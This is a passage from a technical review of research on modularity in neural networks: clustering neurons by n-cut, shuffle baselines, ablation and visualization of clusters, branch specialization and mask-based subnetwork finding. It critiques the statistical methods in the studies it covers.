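Most conditions in the 2021 paper had five networks, too few for even a result of five out of five to be conclusive. If only 55% of networks trained in some way were more clustered than their shuffled versions, all five networks in a sample would still pass that test about one time in 20. Small differences between conditions, such as three networks against five, are weak evidence that the conditions differ.

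Running many tests is less of a problem. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* states that its significance levels omit the usual correction for multiple tests. In the later paper, Filan and colleagues made 80 measurements of MLPs trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, measuring each network before and after pruning. By chance, one or two of these measurements would fall below all 50 shuffles, but 47 did. Multiple testing therefore doesn't threaten the overall finding, but an isolated result, such as the single success among five unpruned MNIST networks trained with L2, could easily be luck.

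Clustering was less stable for the networks trained on ImageNet. The k-means step starts from randomly placed centres and can produce different clusters, so Filan and colleagues raised the number of starts from ten to 100. Even then, the n-cuts of ResNet-18's shuffles had a standard deviation of 0.28, compared with 0.001 for ResNet-34's. Neither the Z-score nor the gap in n-cut between a network and its shuffles is therefore a good guide on its own to which network has more structure. ResNet-18 had a far larger gap than ResNet-34 (0.61 against 0.057) but a far weaker Z-score (about −2 against −57).

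### What shuffling destroys

Shuffling the weights within each layer destroys clusters, but it also evens out differences in neurons' overall connection strength. In the four-neuron network with two weights of 3 and two of 1, suppose both weights of 3 belong to input a. The best n-cut is then 1.07, higher than the average of 0.88 over all arrangements, so the network would count as less clusterable than its average shuffle just because one input has stronger connections than the other.

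Uneven neurons could therefore hide clusters, and they may help explain why some networks, including half of the CIFAR-10 MLPs trained without dropout, scored above all their shuffles. Other regularities could also affect the scores. For example, the border pixels of MNIST images are nearly always black, so their weights hardly change during training, but a shuffle spreads those weights over the whole image.

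The topology-preserving shuffles partly address this problem. They keep each neuron's number of links but not the total strength of those links. Pruned MLPs still had lower n-cuts than these shuffles, which is reassuring. An even stricter test would keep each neuron's total incoming and outgoing strength fixed and randomize only which neurons it connects to.

### Lessons from network science

Researchers who study social and biological networks ran into similar problems earlier, mostly with the modularity score Q. *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* (Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, 2004) showed that graphs with random links can have a high Q. One of its examples has 200 nodes, with a 2% chance of a link between any two. If we assign the nodes to seven groups at random, each group contains about eight links. But there are so many ways to form the groups that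 some division typically has about 36 links inside each, which gives a Q of about 0.49.

This applies fully to the n-cut, which also comes from a search over an enormous number of divisions. For clusters of equal volume, the two scores are even interchangeable:

Q = (k − 1 − n-cut) / k

By this formula, the pruned MNIST MLPs trained with dropout, which have an n-cut of 8.350, have a Q of about 0.22, less than half that of the random graph. The comparison is unfair because sparse graphs reach a higher Q by chance, and the random graph has about four links per node while the pruned MLPs have about 44. A Q score therefore means little by itself. Guimerà and colleagues concluded that researchers must always compare modularity with a random baseline, and the shuffled copies are one such baseline.

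*The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts* (Good, de Montjoye and Clauset, 2009) shows that a network with real modules usually has a huge number of different divisions with almost the same Q, a problem that a baseline does not help with. With 20 equal modules, merging any two of them lowers Q by at most 0.005, and there are at least 2¹⁹, or about 500,000, ways to combine modules.

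High-scoring divisions of the same network can disagree even about its largest modules. Good and colleagues sampled such divisions of the chemical reaction network (482 nodes in its main part) of the bacterium *Treponema pallidum*. To see whether the disagreements concerned only small modules, they kept the nine largest modules in each division and merged the rest. The average distance between divisions fell by only 0.05%, so nearly all the disagreement was about which nodes belonged to the largest modules.

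Good and colleagues expect other methods to behave similarly, and they expect the problem to be worse in most weighted networks. The n-cut can have this problem too. Suppose a network has 24 equal groups with no links between them, and we ask for 12 clusters. There are more than 300 billion ways to pair up the groups, and all of them correctly score an n-cut of 0, so the choice among them is arbitrary.

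It is therefore safer to claim that a network is clusterable than to claim that particular neurons form a cluster, but the second claim matters more to anyone who wants to study or remove a cluster. Running k-means from more starting points helps find a good division but doesn't show whether equally good divisions group the neurons differently. To check this, researchers would have to compare the divisions, or combine them and keep only the groupings that recur, as Good and colleagues suggest.

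Another known flaw of Q is that it can favour merging groups that are clearly separate. In a ring of 24 tightly connected groups of five nodes, with one link between neighbouring groups, keeping every group separate scores 0.8674, but merging neighbouring groups in pairs scores 0.8712. This happens because Q relies on an assumption about how many links chance would put between two groups. The flaw applies less directly to the Berkeley method, because the n-cut makes no such assumption and the number of clusters is fixed in advance. But the method has a cruder version of the problem, since it returns 12 clusters whether the network has five natural groups or 50.

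### Separate modules that do not specialize

Even if the clusters are real and the algorithm finds the right ones, they may not do different things. Béna and Goodman tested this in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* by building the modules themselves. Their network has two recurrent modules of 25 neurons, with every possible connection inside each module and only a fraction p of the possible connections between them. Each module receives its own handwritten digit. The network has to output one of the digits if both are odd or both are even, and the other digit if one is odd and the other even.

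This task is ideal for a division of labour. Each module can recognize its own digit and tell the other only whether it is odd or even, a single bit of information. Because the researchers set p, they also control the modularity score:

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

Here Q equals 0.5 minus the share of all links that run between the modules. It ranges from 0, when the modules are fully connected to each other, to almost 0.5, when a single link runs in each direction.

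Béna and Goodman measured specialization in three ways:

- They trained a new readout on the activity of one module to see which of the two digits it could identify.
- They silenced one module and measured how much worse a shared readout became at identifying each digit.
- They kept one digit the same, varied the other, and measured how similar the module's activity remained.

On all three measures, specialization was weak even when Q was above 0.4, and it rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum. At a Q of 0.4, only one link in ten runs between the modules (about 69 of the 625 possible links in each direction), but that was enough for the modules to share most of the work. An earlier version of the study, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021), used modules of 100 neurons. On two of its measures, specialization began to rise only when fewer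 than 1% of the possible links between modules were present (a Q above 0.49). On the third, which used a weight mask trained for each digit, specialization rose substantially from a Q of about 0.4.

With 12 clusters, most of the image classifiers that Filan and colleagues measured are well below these levels. On a scale where 0 is a random division and 1 is complete separation, two modules with a Q of 0.4 score 0.8. The pruned MNIST MLPs trained with dropout score 0.24, and the pruned VGGs trained with dropout score 0.42. Inception-V3, trained on ImageNet, comes closest at 0.74, but its shuffled copies score 0.73, and the researchers think its low n-cut probably comes from its modular architecture. If the same rule held for all these networks, their clusters would specialize only weakly at best.

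But even in the toy network, the rule depends on the circumstances. Specialization was stronger when modules had fewer neurons or fewer links between them. When both modules saw both digits, specialization was much weaker and depended mainly on module size, appearing when one module was too small to recognize both digits. Specialization also changed from moment to moment. With many links, it dropped sharply as soon as the modules began to communicate, and when the images were noisy, it kept falling because each new exchange brought useful information.

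Béna and Goodman also note that their measures can miss some kinds of specialization. In some networks, one module made all the decisions while the other supplied it with context. This is a division of labour, but the deciding module gets a low score because it needs information about both digits. They add that Q may not be the best measure of structure, and that their networks are small and their tasks simple. Q also ignores the strength of links, which the n-cut takes into account.

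Studies that force a network's weights into clusters also suggest that such clusters need not be specialized. The clusters in Golechha and colleagues' penalized networks were well separated but no more specialized than those in ordinary networks. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) similarly concludes that enforcing clusterability reduces accuracy and does not give the clusters meaningful roles.

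The main difference from ordinary training is that Béna and Goodman fixed the modules first and then let functions develop in them. In an ordinary network, nobody imposes the clusters, so they could form because certain neurons already work together. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* (2025) describes recurrent networks in which functional specialization came before structural specialization, but an added constraint pushed two groups of neurons in those networks to carry different information. Without it, single neurons responded to a mixture of signals, even in a task with two independent things to remember.

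The toy experiments show that a low n-cut is not enough to infer that a cluster has a function, though they don't prove that the clusters in ordinary networks lack functions. Lange and colleagues also found that input-based and output-based clusters differed, which is another reason for caution. Finding out what a cluster does takes a separate test, such as removing it and seeing which of the network's answers change.

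## Removing and visualizing clusters in image classifiers

Hod and colleagues studied six image classifiers by removing clusters to measure how much accuracy each network lost, and by generating images that excited a cluster's neurons as strongly as possible. More of the clusters were highly important than if neurons had been grouped at random, and in most of the networks the neurons in a cluster tended to respond strongly to the same image. The researchers found hardly any evidence that clusters specialize in particular classes, such as trucks or frogs.

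### Importance and coherence

Local specialization is hard to measure automatically, because only a person can judge whether a sub-task is comprehensible. Hod and colleagues therefore started from an ideal modular network, in which each group of neurons performs exactly one sub-task, no two groups perform the same one, and the overall task requires all of them. Removing a group from such a network would hurt performance, because no other group could perform the same sub-task. The neurons in a group would also respond to related features of the input. They call the first property importance and the second coherence, and use both as stand-ins for specialization.

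Neither importance nor coherence is conclusive evidence. A group of neurons can be important because it does several unrelated things, or coherent because its neurons are copies of one another.

The researchers formed clusters in four ways. They built one graph from the weights and another from the correlations between neurons' activations, then divided each graph both all at once and one layer at a time. They set the number of clusters to 16 in the smaller networks and 32 in those trained on ImageNet. To make the four methods comparable, they split the whole-network clusters into subclusters, one per layer, and used the same number of groups in each layer for the layer-by-layer divisions.

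They then took four measurements of each subcluster:

| Measurement | How it works | Sign of specialization |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy loss | Set all weights into and out of the neurons to zero and record the fall in test accuracy | High (importance) |
| Class range | Subtract the smallest loss on any class from the largest | High (coherence by class) |
| Visualization score | Optimize an image to excite the neurons and record how strongly they respond | High (coherence by visual feature) |
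| Output entropy | Show the network that image and record how undecided its prediction is | Low (coherence by class) |

For example, if removing a subcluster lowers accuracy by 12 percentage points on trucks, 2 points on frogs and an amount in between on every other class, its class range is 10. The optimized image comes from 100 small adjustments to the pixels, each meant to increase the sum of the neurons' absolute activations before the ReLU. Entropy is zero when the network assigns all its probability to one class and highest when it assigns every class the same probability.

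Removing a large group of neurons does more damage than removing a small one, and some layers matter more than others. The researchers therefore compared each subcluster with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. They left out subclusters with only one neuron and those that filled a whole layer.

### The Fisher statistic and the effect measure

A subcluster and its 19 random groups can be ranked from 1 (most specialized) to 20. Hod and colleagues converted the subcluster's rank into a percentile, which is 0.025 for first place, 0.075 for second and 0.975 for last. They combined the percentiles p₁, …, pₙ of a network's n subclusters into the Fisher statistic:

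F = −(1/n) Σᵢ ln pᵢ

A subcluster ranked first contributes 3.69 to the sum, and one ranked last contributes only 0.025. If subclusters were no different from random groups, all 20 ranks would be equally likely and F would average 0.98. A higher F means that unusually many subclusters rank near the top.

If the percentiles were random and independent, 2nF would follow a chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom, so the researchers used that distribution to get a p-value. They trained five copies of each smaller network and combined the five p-values. They then corrected for the number of tests with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results to 5%. After the correction, results counted as significant only if their p-value was 0.025 or less.

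Because first places count for so much, F can be high even when most subclusters rank poorly. If 40% of subclusters came first and 60% came last, F would be about 1.5. The researchers therefore also calculated an effect measure, the average over subclusters of

2x / (x + m)

where x is the subcluster's own measurement and m is the mean for its random groups. The researchers set x to zero when removing a subcluster improved accuracy, so the effect measure runs from 0 to 2. It equals 1 when x and m are equal. If removing every subcluster did 50% more damage than removing a random group, it would be 1.2.

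A value below 1 does not prove that clusters matter less than random groups, because random groups also average below 1 when some matter more than others. Suppose that half of the possible groups in a layer cause no loss of accuracy when removed and the other half cause a loss of two points each, so m is 1. The first half score 0 and the second half score 4/3, so random groups compared with other random groups would average 0.67. The more unevenly importance is spread, the further this chance level falls below 1, which makes values above 1 more convincing than they look.

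### Some clusters matter a lot

The table shows the Fisher statistic for accuracy loss, with the effect measure in brackets.

| Network and images | Weights, whole network | Weights, by layer | Activations, whole network | Activations, by layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 2.13 (1.123) | 2.05 (1.061) | 1.46 (0.883) | 1.69 (0.929) |
| Small CNN, MNIST | 1.29 (0.837) | 1.10 (0.814) | 1.73 (1.078) | 1.46 (0.939) |
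| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 (0.682) | 1.15 (0.808) | 1.40 (0.926) | 1.56 (0.956) |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 (1.205) | 2.15 (1.168) | 1.89 (1.129) | 1.66 (1.063) |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.42 (0.926) | 1.29 (0.971) | 1.30 (0.979) | 1.31 (0.983) |

Every Fisher statistic except the small CNN's 1.10 is significantly above chance. In VGG-16, the clearest case, all four methods found subclusters that were more important than random groups, both on average and more often than chance would predict. Its effect measure of 1.205 means that removing a subcluster did about 50% more damage than removing a random group. The weight graph did at least as well as the activation graph here, even though it contains no information about how the network responds to images.

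The VGG trained on CIFAR-10 has a Fisher statistic of 1.50 but an effect measure of only 0.682. Hod and colleagues take this to mean that the method found some important subclusters, but that the typical one is at most as important as a random group. The first claim is well supported, but the second is less certain because the effect measure can fall this low by chance when importance is uneven.

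Weakly connected channels could explain both numbers. The researchers trained this network with dropout and an L2 penalty, which can produce small detached groups, and removing those groups would have almost no effect. The effect measure also fell as the number of clusters rose, from 0.910 with eight clusters to 0.737 with 12 and 0.682 with 16, as expected if the extra clusters were mostly such groups. Reporting the size and total edge weight of each subcluster would show whether this explanation is correct.

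Important clusters can also exist in networks that are no more clusterable than their shuffled copies, so comparing n-cuts is a poor guide to whether a network contains any. Filan and colleagues found that small CNNs trained on MNIST had about the same n-cut as their shuffles, but the weight clusters of similar CNNs have a significant Fisher statistic of 1.29 in the table.

The p-values need some caution. VGG-16's is about 3 × 10⁻²³ for clusters from the whole weight graph, but the calculation treats subclusters from the same network, and often the same layer, as independent. The ImageNet results come from only one trained copy of each network. The random groups match each subcluster in size and layer but not in connection strength, so some subclusters may matter more only because their neurons are strongly connected.

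### Clusters share visual features but not classes

The next table has the same layout but shows the visualization score, the test of whether one image can excite a whole subcluster.

| Network and images | Weights, whole network | Weights, by layer | Activations, whole network | Activations, by layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 1.32 (1.003) | 1.21 (1.024) | 1.34 (1.020) | 1.36 (1.026) |
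| Small CNN, MNIST | 1.10 (0.998) | 1.02 (1.004) | 1.09 (0.933) | 1.05 (0.925) |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.46 (0.871) | 1.00 (1.013) | 2.34 (1.327) | 2.67 (1.379) |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 1.72 (1.043) | 1.90 (1.076) | 1.82 (1.066) | 1.85 (1.056) |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.91 (1.061) | 2.23 (1.099) | 1.87 (1.046) | 2.01 (1.081) |

Fifteen of the 20 Fisher statistics are significant. The exceptions are all four for the small CNN and one for the CIFAR-10 VGG. Most of the differences are small. An effect measure of 1.06 means that the best image for a subcluster excites it about 13% more than the best image for a random group excites that group. Only the activation clusters of the CIFAR-10 VGG show a large difference, responding about twice as strongly as random groups.

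The visualization score is also an imperfect measure of coherence. Neurons with large incoming weights have large activations, so a group of them can score well without detecting related features.

The results for classes are much weaker. Only two of the 20 tests of class range and four of the 20 tests of output entropy were significant. In the ImageNet VGG-16, removing a subcluster did more damage than removing a random group, but the damage was more even across classes, with Fisher statistics for class range between 0.49 and 0.70. We would expect this if the network's important clusters detect features that many classes share, such as edges or textures.

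The CIFAR-10 VGG is an exception. Its weight clusters had a Fisher statistic of 2.12 for class range, so some of them mattered far more for certain classes than for others. The effect measure was only 0.407, so at most a minority of subclusters showed this pattern. It also appeared with 8 and 12 clusters.

Filan's dissertation describes the lack of class-specific structure as a "negative result", in some tension with the common view that neurons detect high-level features. If neurons detected wheels or whiskers, some of them should matter more for some classes than for others. But class range depends on only two classes, the most and the least affected. In a network with 1,000 classes, a cluster that mattered for a hundred dog breeds could have the same class range as one that mattered for a single breed.

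The evidence supports the claim that clustering finds important groups of neurons more often than random selection does. *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, a workshop paper by the same group (Casper, Hod and colleagues), goes too far in describing image classifiers as "often highly clusterable and locally specialized". Hod and colleagues are more careful, and present their method as a way to screen a network for groups worth studying. The method doesn't identify a group's sub-task or how groups work together, and they acknowledge that an important and coherent group may still make no sense to a person.

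### A case where the sub-task is known

Hod and colleagues also studied MLPs trained on the halves-diff task, which requires adding two digits shown side by side. The n-cut could not show whether the clusters in these networks matched the two digits.

The researchers correlated each first-layer neuron's activation with the brightness of every pixel to map which pixels the neuron responds to. They flipped the sign of some maps so that neurons with opposite responses would not cancel out, then averaged the maps within each subcluster. Almost all the subclusters responded mainly to one half of the image, and did so more clearly than random groups of the same size.

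This is the most direct evidence that clusters in the weights can correspond to the parts of a task. It is limited to the first layer, where a neuron can specialize in one digit just by having weak connections to half the pixels. The comparison was also visual, with no statistic for how strongly each group favoured one side. It is still unknown whether the later layers contain a separate group that recognizes each digit.

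### Could the clusters be redundant copies?

Lange and colleagues suggested that dropout produces groups of near-duplicate neurons, and such groups could pass both tests. Copies respond to the same image, so they are coherent. They can also seem important, because removing a whole group eliminates its function, while removing the same number of random neurons usually leaves some copies of each removed neuron in place.

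Hod and colleagues give two reasons to think that redundancy is not the whole explanation. The first is that activation graphs should find copies better than weight graphs do, yet across all the networks, activation clusters were not consistently more important or coherent than weight clusters. But in the CIFAR-10 VGG, which they trained with dropout, activation clusters were far more visually coherent, as redundancy would predict.

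The second reason comes from VGGs trained without dropout or L2, which should have fewer copies. The researchers report that these networks were in many cases more important and coherent than the regularized ones. However, their tables give the same 16 values for the unregularized networks in the removal test and the visualization test. Two different tests would not agree to the last digit, so one set was probably copied by mistake. Filan's dissertation repeats the error.

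The values appear to belong to the visualization test, because their standard errors for the first effect measure are between 0.003 and 0.007. The regularized networks' errors are similar in that test and about ten times larger in the removal test. If so, the Fisher statistic for visualization score was lower without regularization under all four clustering methods, and fell from 2.67 to 1.76 for activation clusters formed by layer. That would favour redundancy as a partial explanation. It would also mean that there are no published removal results for unregularized VGGs. Rerunning the removal test on them would take little compute and fill that gap.

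### Circuits that researchers traced by hand

Clustering finds groups of neurons but doesn't explain them. Other researchers have instead started with neurons whose role they understood and followed the connections between them. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) did this in *Zoom In* for InceptionV1, a CNN trained on ImageNet. They call a set of features and the weights between them a circuit.

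One of their circuits detects cars. A neuron in a middle-to-late layer has strong connections from wheel detectors at the bottom of its field of view and from window detectors at the top. Another circuit detects dogs' heads over three layers. One pathway detects heads facing left, and a mirror-image pathway detects heads facing right. The two pathways inhibit each other, and later neurons respond to heads facing either way.

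The best-supported example is a family of neurons that detect curves, each at a different angle. They respond to curves in photographs and in artificial images, and rotating an image shifts the response from one neuron to the next. Olah and colleagues also used their understanding of how the circuit worked to set the weights of a replacement by hand, and the replacement behaved much like the original.

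These circuits show that ordinary training can produce groups of neurons with sub-tasks that people can understand. But they are selected examples, and there is no estimate of how much of the network consists of such circuits. When they published the dog-head circuit, the researchers had not yet tested their account of it by editing the weights.

Circuits of this kind may also be hard to find by clustering. The weight graph ignores the sign of each connection, so strong inhibition between the left-facing and right-facing pathways would tend to put both in the same cluster. The car circuit is even harder to find, because the next layer spreads the information about cars over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, instead of having a dedicated car detector. Olah and colleagues call this superposition. They think it saves neurons, and that it works because cars and dogs seldom appear together.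 A cluster that contained those neurons would have two unrelated functions, and removing it would damage both.

### Parallel branches

Some networks have layers that split into branches. Neurons in different branches cannot exchange information until the branches rejoin, but this design doesn't reward specialization. *Branch Specialization* (Voss, Goh and colleagues, 2021) examined what each branch learned.

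The earliest example is AlexNet, whose designers split its first two layers into two branches to train it on two processors. One branch learned to detect black-and-white edges, and the other colours. The same division appears when researchers retrain AlexNet, train it on photographs of places instead of ImageNet, or split the early layers of other networks in two.

Most layers of InceptionV1 have four branches. In one layer, all 30 neurons that detect curves and related shapes are in the same branch, which contains 96 of the layer's 480 neurons. If the 30 neurons were scattered at random, the probability of this would be less than 1 in 10²⁰. In the previous layer, all nine neurons that distinguish colour from black and white are in a branch that contains 32 of the 256 neurons, which would have a probability of less than 1 in 10⁸. The researchers noticed these patterns before calculating the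 probabilities, but the probabilities are far too small for selective reporting to explain the patterns.

Besides being separate, though, the branches differ in filter size. Both of these branches use five-by-five filters, while the others use smaller ones, and larger filters might simply suit certain features. Voss and colleagues reply that the two layers contain similar features, so filter size alone would not put colour in the five-by-five branch of one layer and curves in the five-by-five branch of the other. *What Matters In Branch Specialization?* supports them with a toy experiment in which networks estimated the angle, colour and size of simple striped patterns. Tasks tended to go to the branches best suited to them, but even identical branches tended to specialize.

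Voss and colleagues also tested whether the same groups form without branches, which is more relevant to ordinary networks. They applied singular value decomposition to the absolute weights between the first two convolutional layers of InceptionV1, which have no branches, to find the main ways in which neurons differ in their connections. The largest difference was between colour and black-and-white neurons, and the second seemed to be between coarse and fine patterns. They then trained a small network with four branches in its first layer, and the branches divided by both colour and coarseness.

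Because the prediction succeeded, this is good evidence that branches reinforce a division that already exists in the weights. However, it covers only two early layers, and the researchers didn't compare the weights with shuffled copies. In AlexNet's later layers, they found dozens of small groups and could not be confident that these were more than noise.

*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) extended the search to later layers, where many neurons respond to several unrelated things. It used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list, here 32 at a time. The large-filter branch contained many features for animals in four successive layers. In the first of these layers, the features concerned an animal's position or the direction it faced, and in the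 last two they concerned particular species.

In one of these layers, the large-filter branch accounted for only about 40% to 60% of a typical animal feature, so the specialization is partial. Bozoukov also relied on examples and did not classify every feature in each branch.

### Faces, scenes and words

Class-specific groups of neurons do exist in ordinary image networks, although Hod and colleagues found little sign of them. In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022) trained networks to recognize faces, objects or both. Networks trained on one task did poorly on the other. Networks trained on both separated into one system for faces and another for objects, even though nothing in their design or training required it.

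How much a network separates two tasks depends on the tasks. In a talk on this work, Dobs reported less separation when the second task was to recognize food or cars instead of faces. Recognizing faces may require features that are of little use for other objects, whereas a network can recognize cars with much the same features it uses for everything else. This fits the earlier finding that paired images raise relative clusterability when the network must work out two unrelated things.

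Clusters can form even when a network isn't trained on separate tasks. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) trained AlexNet on ImageNet without labels. The network only had to give similar outputs for altered versions of the same image while keeping its output dimensions as independent as possible. They then looked for neurons that responded more to faces, bodies, scenes or written words than to the other kinds of image, much as neuroscientists locate such regions in the brain.

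In one late layer, 35.7% of neurons were selective for one of the four categories, compared with 14.6% in an untrained network. Only the trained network's neurons kept their preferences when the researchers switched to a second set of images, so the reliable selectivity comes from training.

Prince and colleagues next silenced all the neurons selective for one category and measured the loss of accuracy on each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They repeated this for the other categories and compared the patterns of loss. The average correlation between two patterns was 0.02, and for faces and scenes it was −0.21. The groups of neurons therefore contribute to the recognition of different classes. If every removal had hurt the classes that are hardest to recognize, the correlations would have been strongly positive.

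The two studies chose their neurons differently, which probably explains why their results differ. Prince and colleagues selected neurons by category and removed them from many layers at once. Hod and colleagues selected them by their connections or by general similarity of response, and removed them from one layer at a time. So groups of neurons that serve particular classes can exist even if clustering returns different groups. Nobody has checked whether face-selective neurons in such a network are more strongly connected to one another than to the rest, although the n-cut method could be used to test this directly.

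*Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* (2026) suggests that ordinary training leaves class-specific groups less concentrated than they could be. For each of 20 classes, the study selected 16 units that responded strongly to it and measured their causal effect. The average score for this effect was 1.68 in an ordinary network and 2.79 in one trained to place similar units near each other.

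### Functions that share the same neurons

All these tests rest on the assumption that a function belongs to a particular set of neurons. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) tested this assumption in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, using the content of an image (what it depicts) and its style (for example, the manner of a particular painter). They tried to divide a layer's activity into a part for content, a part for style and a remainder. In the strictest version, each part had to be a set of neurons. In two looser versions, each part could be a set of combinations of neurons, obtained by a rotation in one version and by a more general linear transformation in the other.

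Each test image shared its content with 99 others and its style with another 99. A good style part should place an image close to others in the same style, and a content part should not. For an image transformer called Swin-Base, the table shows how many times more often an image's 99 nearest neighbours shared its style in the style part than in the content part, and how many times more often they shared its content in the content part than in the style part. A value of 1 means no separation.

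| How the layer was divided | Style | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Into sets of neurons | 1.10 | 1.02 |
| By a rotation | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| By a general linear transformation | 16.1 | 5.3 |

Individual neurons hardly separate content from style, but combinations of neurons separate them well. Most of the other architectures showed the same pattern, though ResNets separated style poorly under every method. Part of the gap between individual neurons and combinations may come from the search, because gradual optimization finds a good rotation more easily than a good assignment of individual neurons. Still, the gap is large, which suggests that clustering neurons can miss a real division of labour.

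The evidence that these combinations do separate work is stronger for recurrent networks than for image classifiers. Saha and colleagues trained recurrent networks on 11 cognitive tasks and removed the part associated with one of two unrelated tasks, then the part associated with the other. They scored how selectively each removal harmed its own task, with 0 meaning no selective damage. In networks whose activations could be negative, removing sets of neurons scored 0.00, while removing combinations scored 0.37 with a rotation and 0.47 with a general transformation. In networks without negative activations, removing sets of neurons already scored 0.59. This agrees with Driscoll and colleagues' findings on activation functions.

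For image networks, the researchers measured only which pictures ended up close together. They propose removing the content part and testing whether a network can still judge texture but no longer recognize objects. This would be equivalent to the removal tests on clusters.

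## Finding the weights that one task needs

Two functions can also share neurons while using entirely different weights. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) objected to clustering neurons for this reason in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* They argued that the weights do the computing and that neurons can be "wires" that carry the results. For example, an LSTM is a recurrent network with gates that control what it remembers. The current input and the stored state can both open the same gate, each through its own weights. A method that assigns whole neurons to clusters cannot separate the two sets of weights. Csordás and colleagues therefore chose a function first and then searched for the weights it needs.

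### Training a mask

Their search finds a subnetwork that can do one sub-task:

1. Train the network on the whole task, then freeze all its weights.
2. Give each weight i an adjustable number lᵢ, which sets the probability of keeping that weight to 1 / (1 + e^(−lᵢ)). The probabilities start at 0.9.
3. Show the network only examples of the sub-task. At each step, draw a random mask from the probabilities, set the dropped weights to zero, and adjust the numbers lᵢ to reduce the error on the sub-task plus a cost, α Σᵢ lᵢ.
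4. At the end, keep every weight whose probability is above one half and set the rest to zero.

The regularization term pushes every lᵢ down, so a weight is kept only if removing it would raise the error enough to outweigh that term. The mask either keeps a weight whole or removes it, because a mask that could also shrink weights might build a new function instead of finding an existing one.

If α is too low, the mask keeps unnecessary weights and two sub-tasks seem to share more weights than they do, while an α that is too high removes weights that the sub-task needs. Csordás and colleagues raised α until a mask trained on the whole task began to lose accuracy, then lowered it slightly.

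It is hard to say how much overlap between two masks counts as a lot, so their main test inverts the first sub-task's mask, removing the weights it had kept. If the first sub-task then fails and the second still works, only the first needs those weights. If both fail, the test doesn't show whether they share a few crucial weights or nearly all of them.

A mask can make even a network with random weights do a task fairly well, so mask training might in principle create a subnetwork rather than find one that was already there. To check, the researchers applied masks to only about half of a network's weights. The masked layers mostly still worked with the unmasked ones, which suggests that they were computing the same thing as before. When the researchers repeated the mask training on a small CNN, the masks also overlapped by 93% on average. That CNN had no dropout, though, and the researchers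 note that dropout would encourage redundant weights, which make masks less repeatable.

### Two operations, and one operation twice

The first experiment used two functions with the same inputs and outputs. An MLP and an LSTM learned to add or multiply two two-digit numbers, keeping the last two digits of the result, with an extra input to specify the operation. The masks for addition and multiplication shared many weights in the input and output layers and fewer in between. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, so the two could share at most 26% of the weights that either one used.

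In the second experiment, the networks received four numbers, a, b, c and d, and had to compute a + b and c + d as separate outputs. Both tasks are addition over the same range of numbers, so one circuit could serve both. An MLP can't use one circuit for two sums at once, so the researchers gave it one pair at a time. They tested the LSTM with one pair at a time and with both pairs together.

The table shows what happened when the researchers removed the weights that one sub-task's mask had kept. All the networks were about 100% accurate before the removal.

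| Network | Weights removed | Accuracy on that sub-task | Accuracy on the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | Addition | 13% | 69% |
| MLP | Multiplication | 17% | 20% |
| LSTM | Addition | 2% | 6% |
| LSTM | Multiplication | 2% | 1% |
| MLP | First sum | 20% | 94% |
| LSTM, both pairs at once | First sum | 2% | 100% |
| LSTM, one pair at a time | First sum | 4% | 96% |

The weights for the two identical sums were far more separate than those for the two different operations. In the LSTM, removing the weights for the first sum reduced accuracy on it almost to the 1% expected from guessing and left accuracy on the second intact. Presenting one pair at a time, which removes any reason to compute both sums at once, made little difference.

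Addition and multiplication were only partly separate. The MLP could still multiply fairly well without addition's weights, but removing either operation's weights left the LSTM unable to do either operation. The masks were more selective than this suggests. With only addition's weights left, the MLP added the numbers even when the input specified multiplication, while the LSTM tended to give answers that were neither the sum nor the product.

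The double-addition result may only reflect the two sums' separate inputs and outputs, since removing the first sum's weights also cuts it off from its own numbers. The researchers repeated the test, removing only hidden-layer weights and keeping all the input and output weights that the whole task needs. The LSTM given both pairs at once scored 16% on the first sum and 97% on the second, and the MLP scored 7% and 62%. This suggests that the two sums also use largely separate weights in the hidden layers, though less so in the MLP.

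In a further variation, the researchers left the input and output layers completely unmasked, and the networks got about 90% on both sums, including the one whose hidden weights had been removed. The hidden layers must have contained other subnetworks that could do the same sum, besides the one the mask had found. "Learned twice" may therefore understate the duplication, and the low scores in the table do not prove that a trained network has only one way to do each sum.

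The method can detect reuse. After training an MLP on double addition, the researchers copied the input and output weights of one pair over those of the other, so that the input to the hidden layers no longer depended on which pair the numbers came from. The masks for the two sums then overlapped almost perfectly in the hidden layers. This also shows that an MLP of this size can do both sums with one circuit, even though training did not lead to that solution.

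### Weights that serve a single class

Csordás and colleagues also trained a small CNN and a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. For each network, they made one mask using all ten classes and ten more masks that each left out one class. They used the all-class mask for the output layer every time, so the omitted class stayed connected to its output. Any drop in performance on that class therefore came from masking the earlier layers, which detect features.

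Accuracy on the omitted class fell by 40% to 60% in the small CNN, while the other classes lost little, and by almost 100% in the ResNet. Without the weights exclusive to their class, airplanes were mostly confused with birds and ships, which often appear against the same blue background, so the remaining features were apparently ones these classes share. Removing dropout from the small CNN made the accuracy losses about 30% to 40% smaller, which the researchers see as consistent with Filan and colleagues' results on dropout.

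I suspect these numbers overstate how much each class depends on its own weights. When a mask is trained without airplanes, "airplane" is never the right answer, so any change that lowers the airplane score also lowers the error. Training therefore favors disabling airplane detection, in addition to dropping the weights that the other nine classes don't need. Repeating the experiment with the omitted class's output excluded from the error calculation would show how much of the damage comes from this effect.

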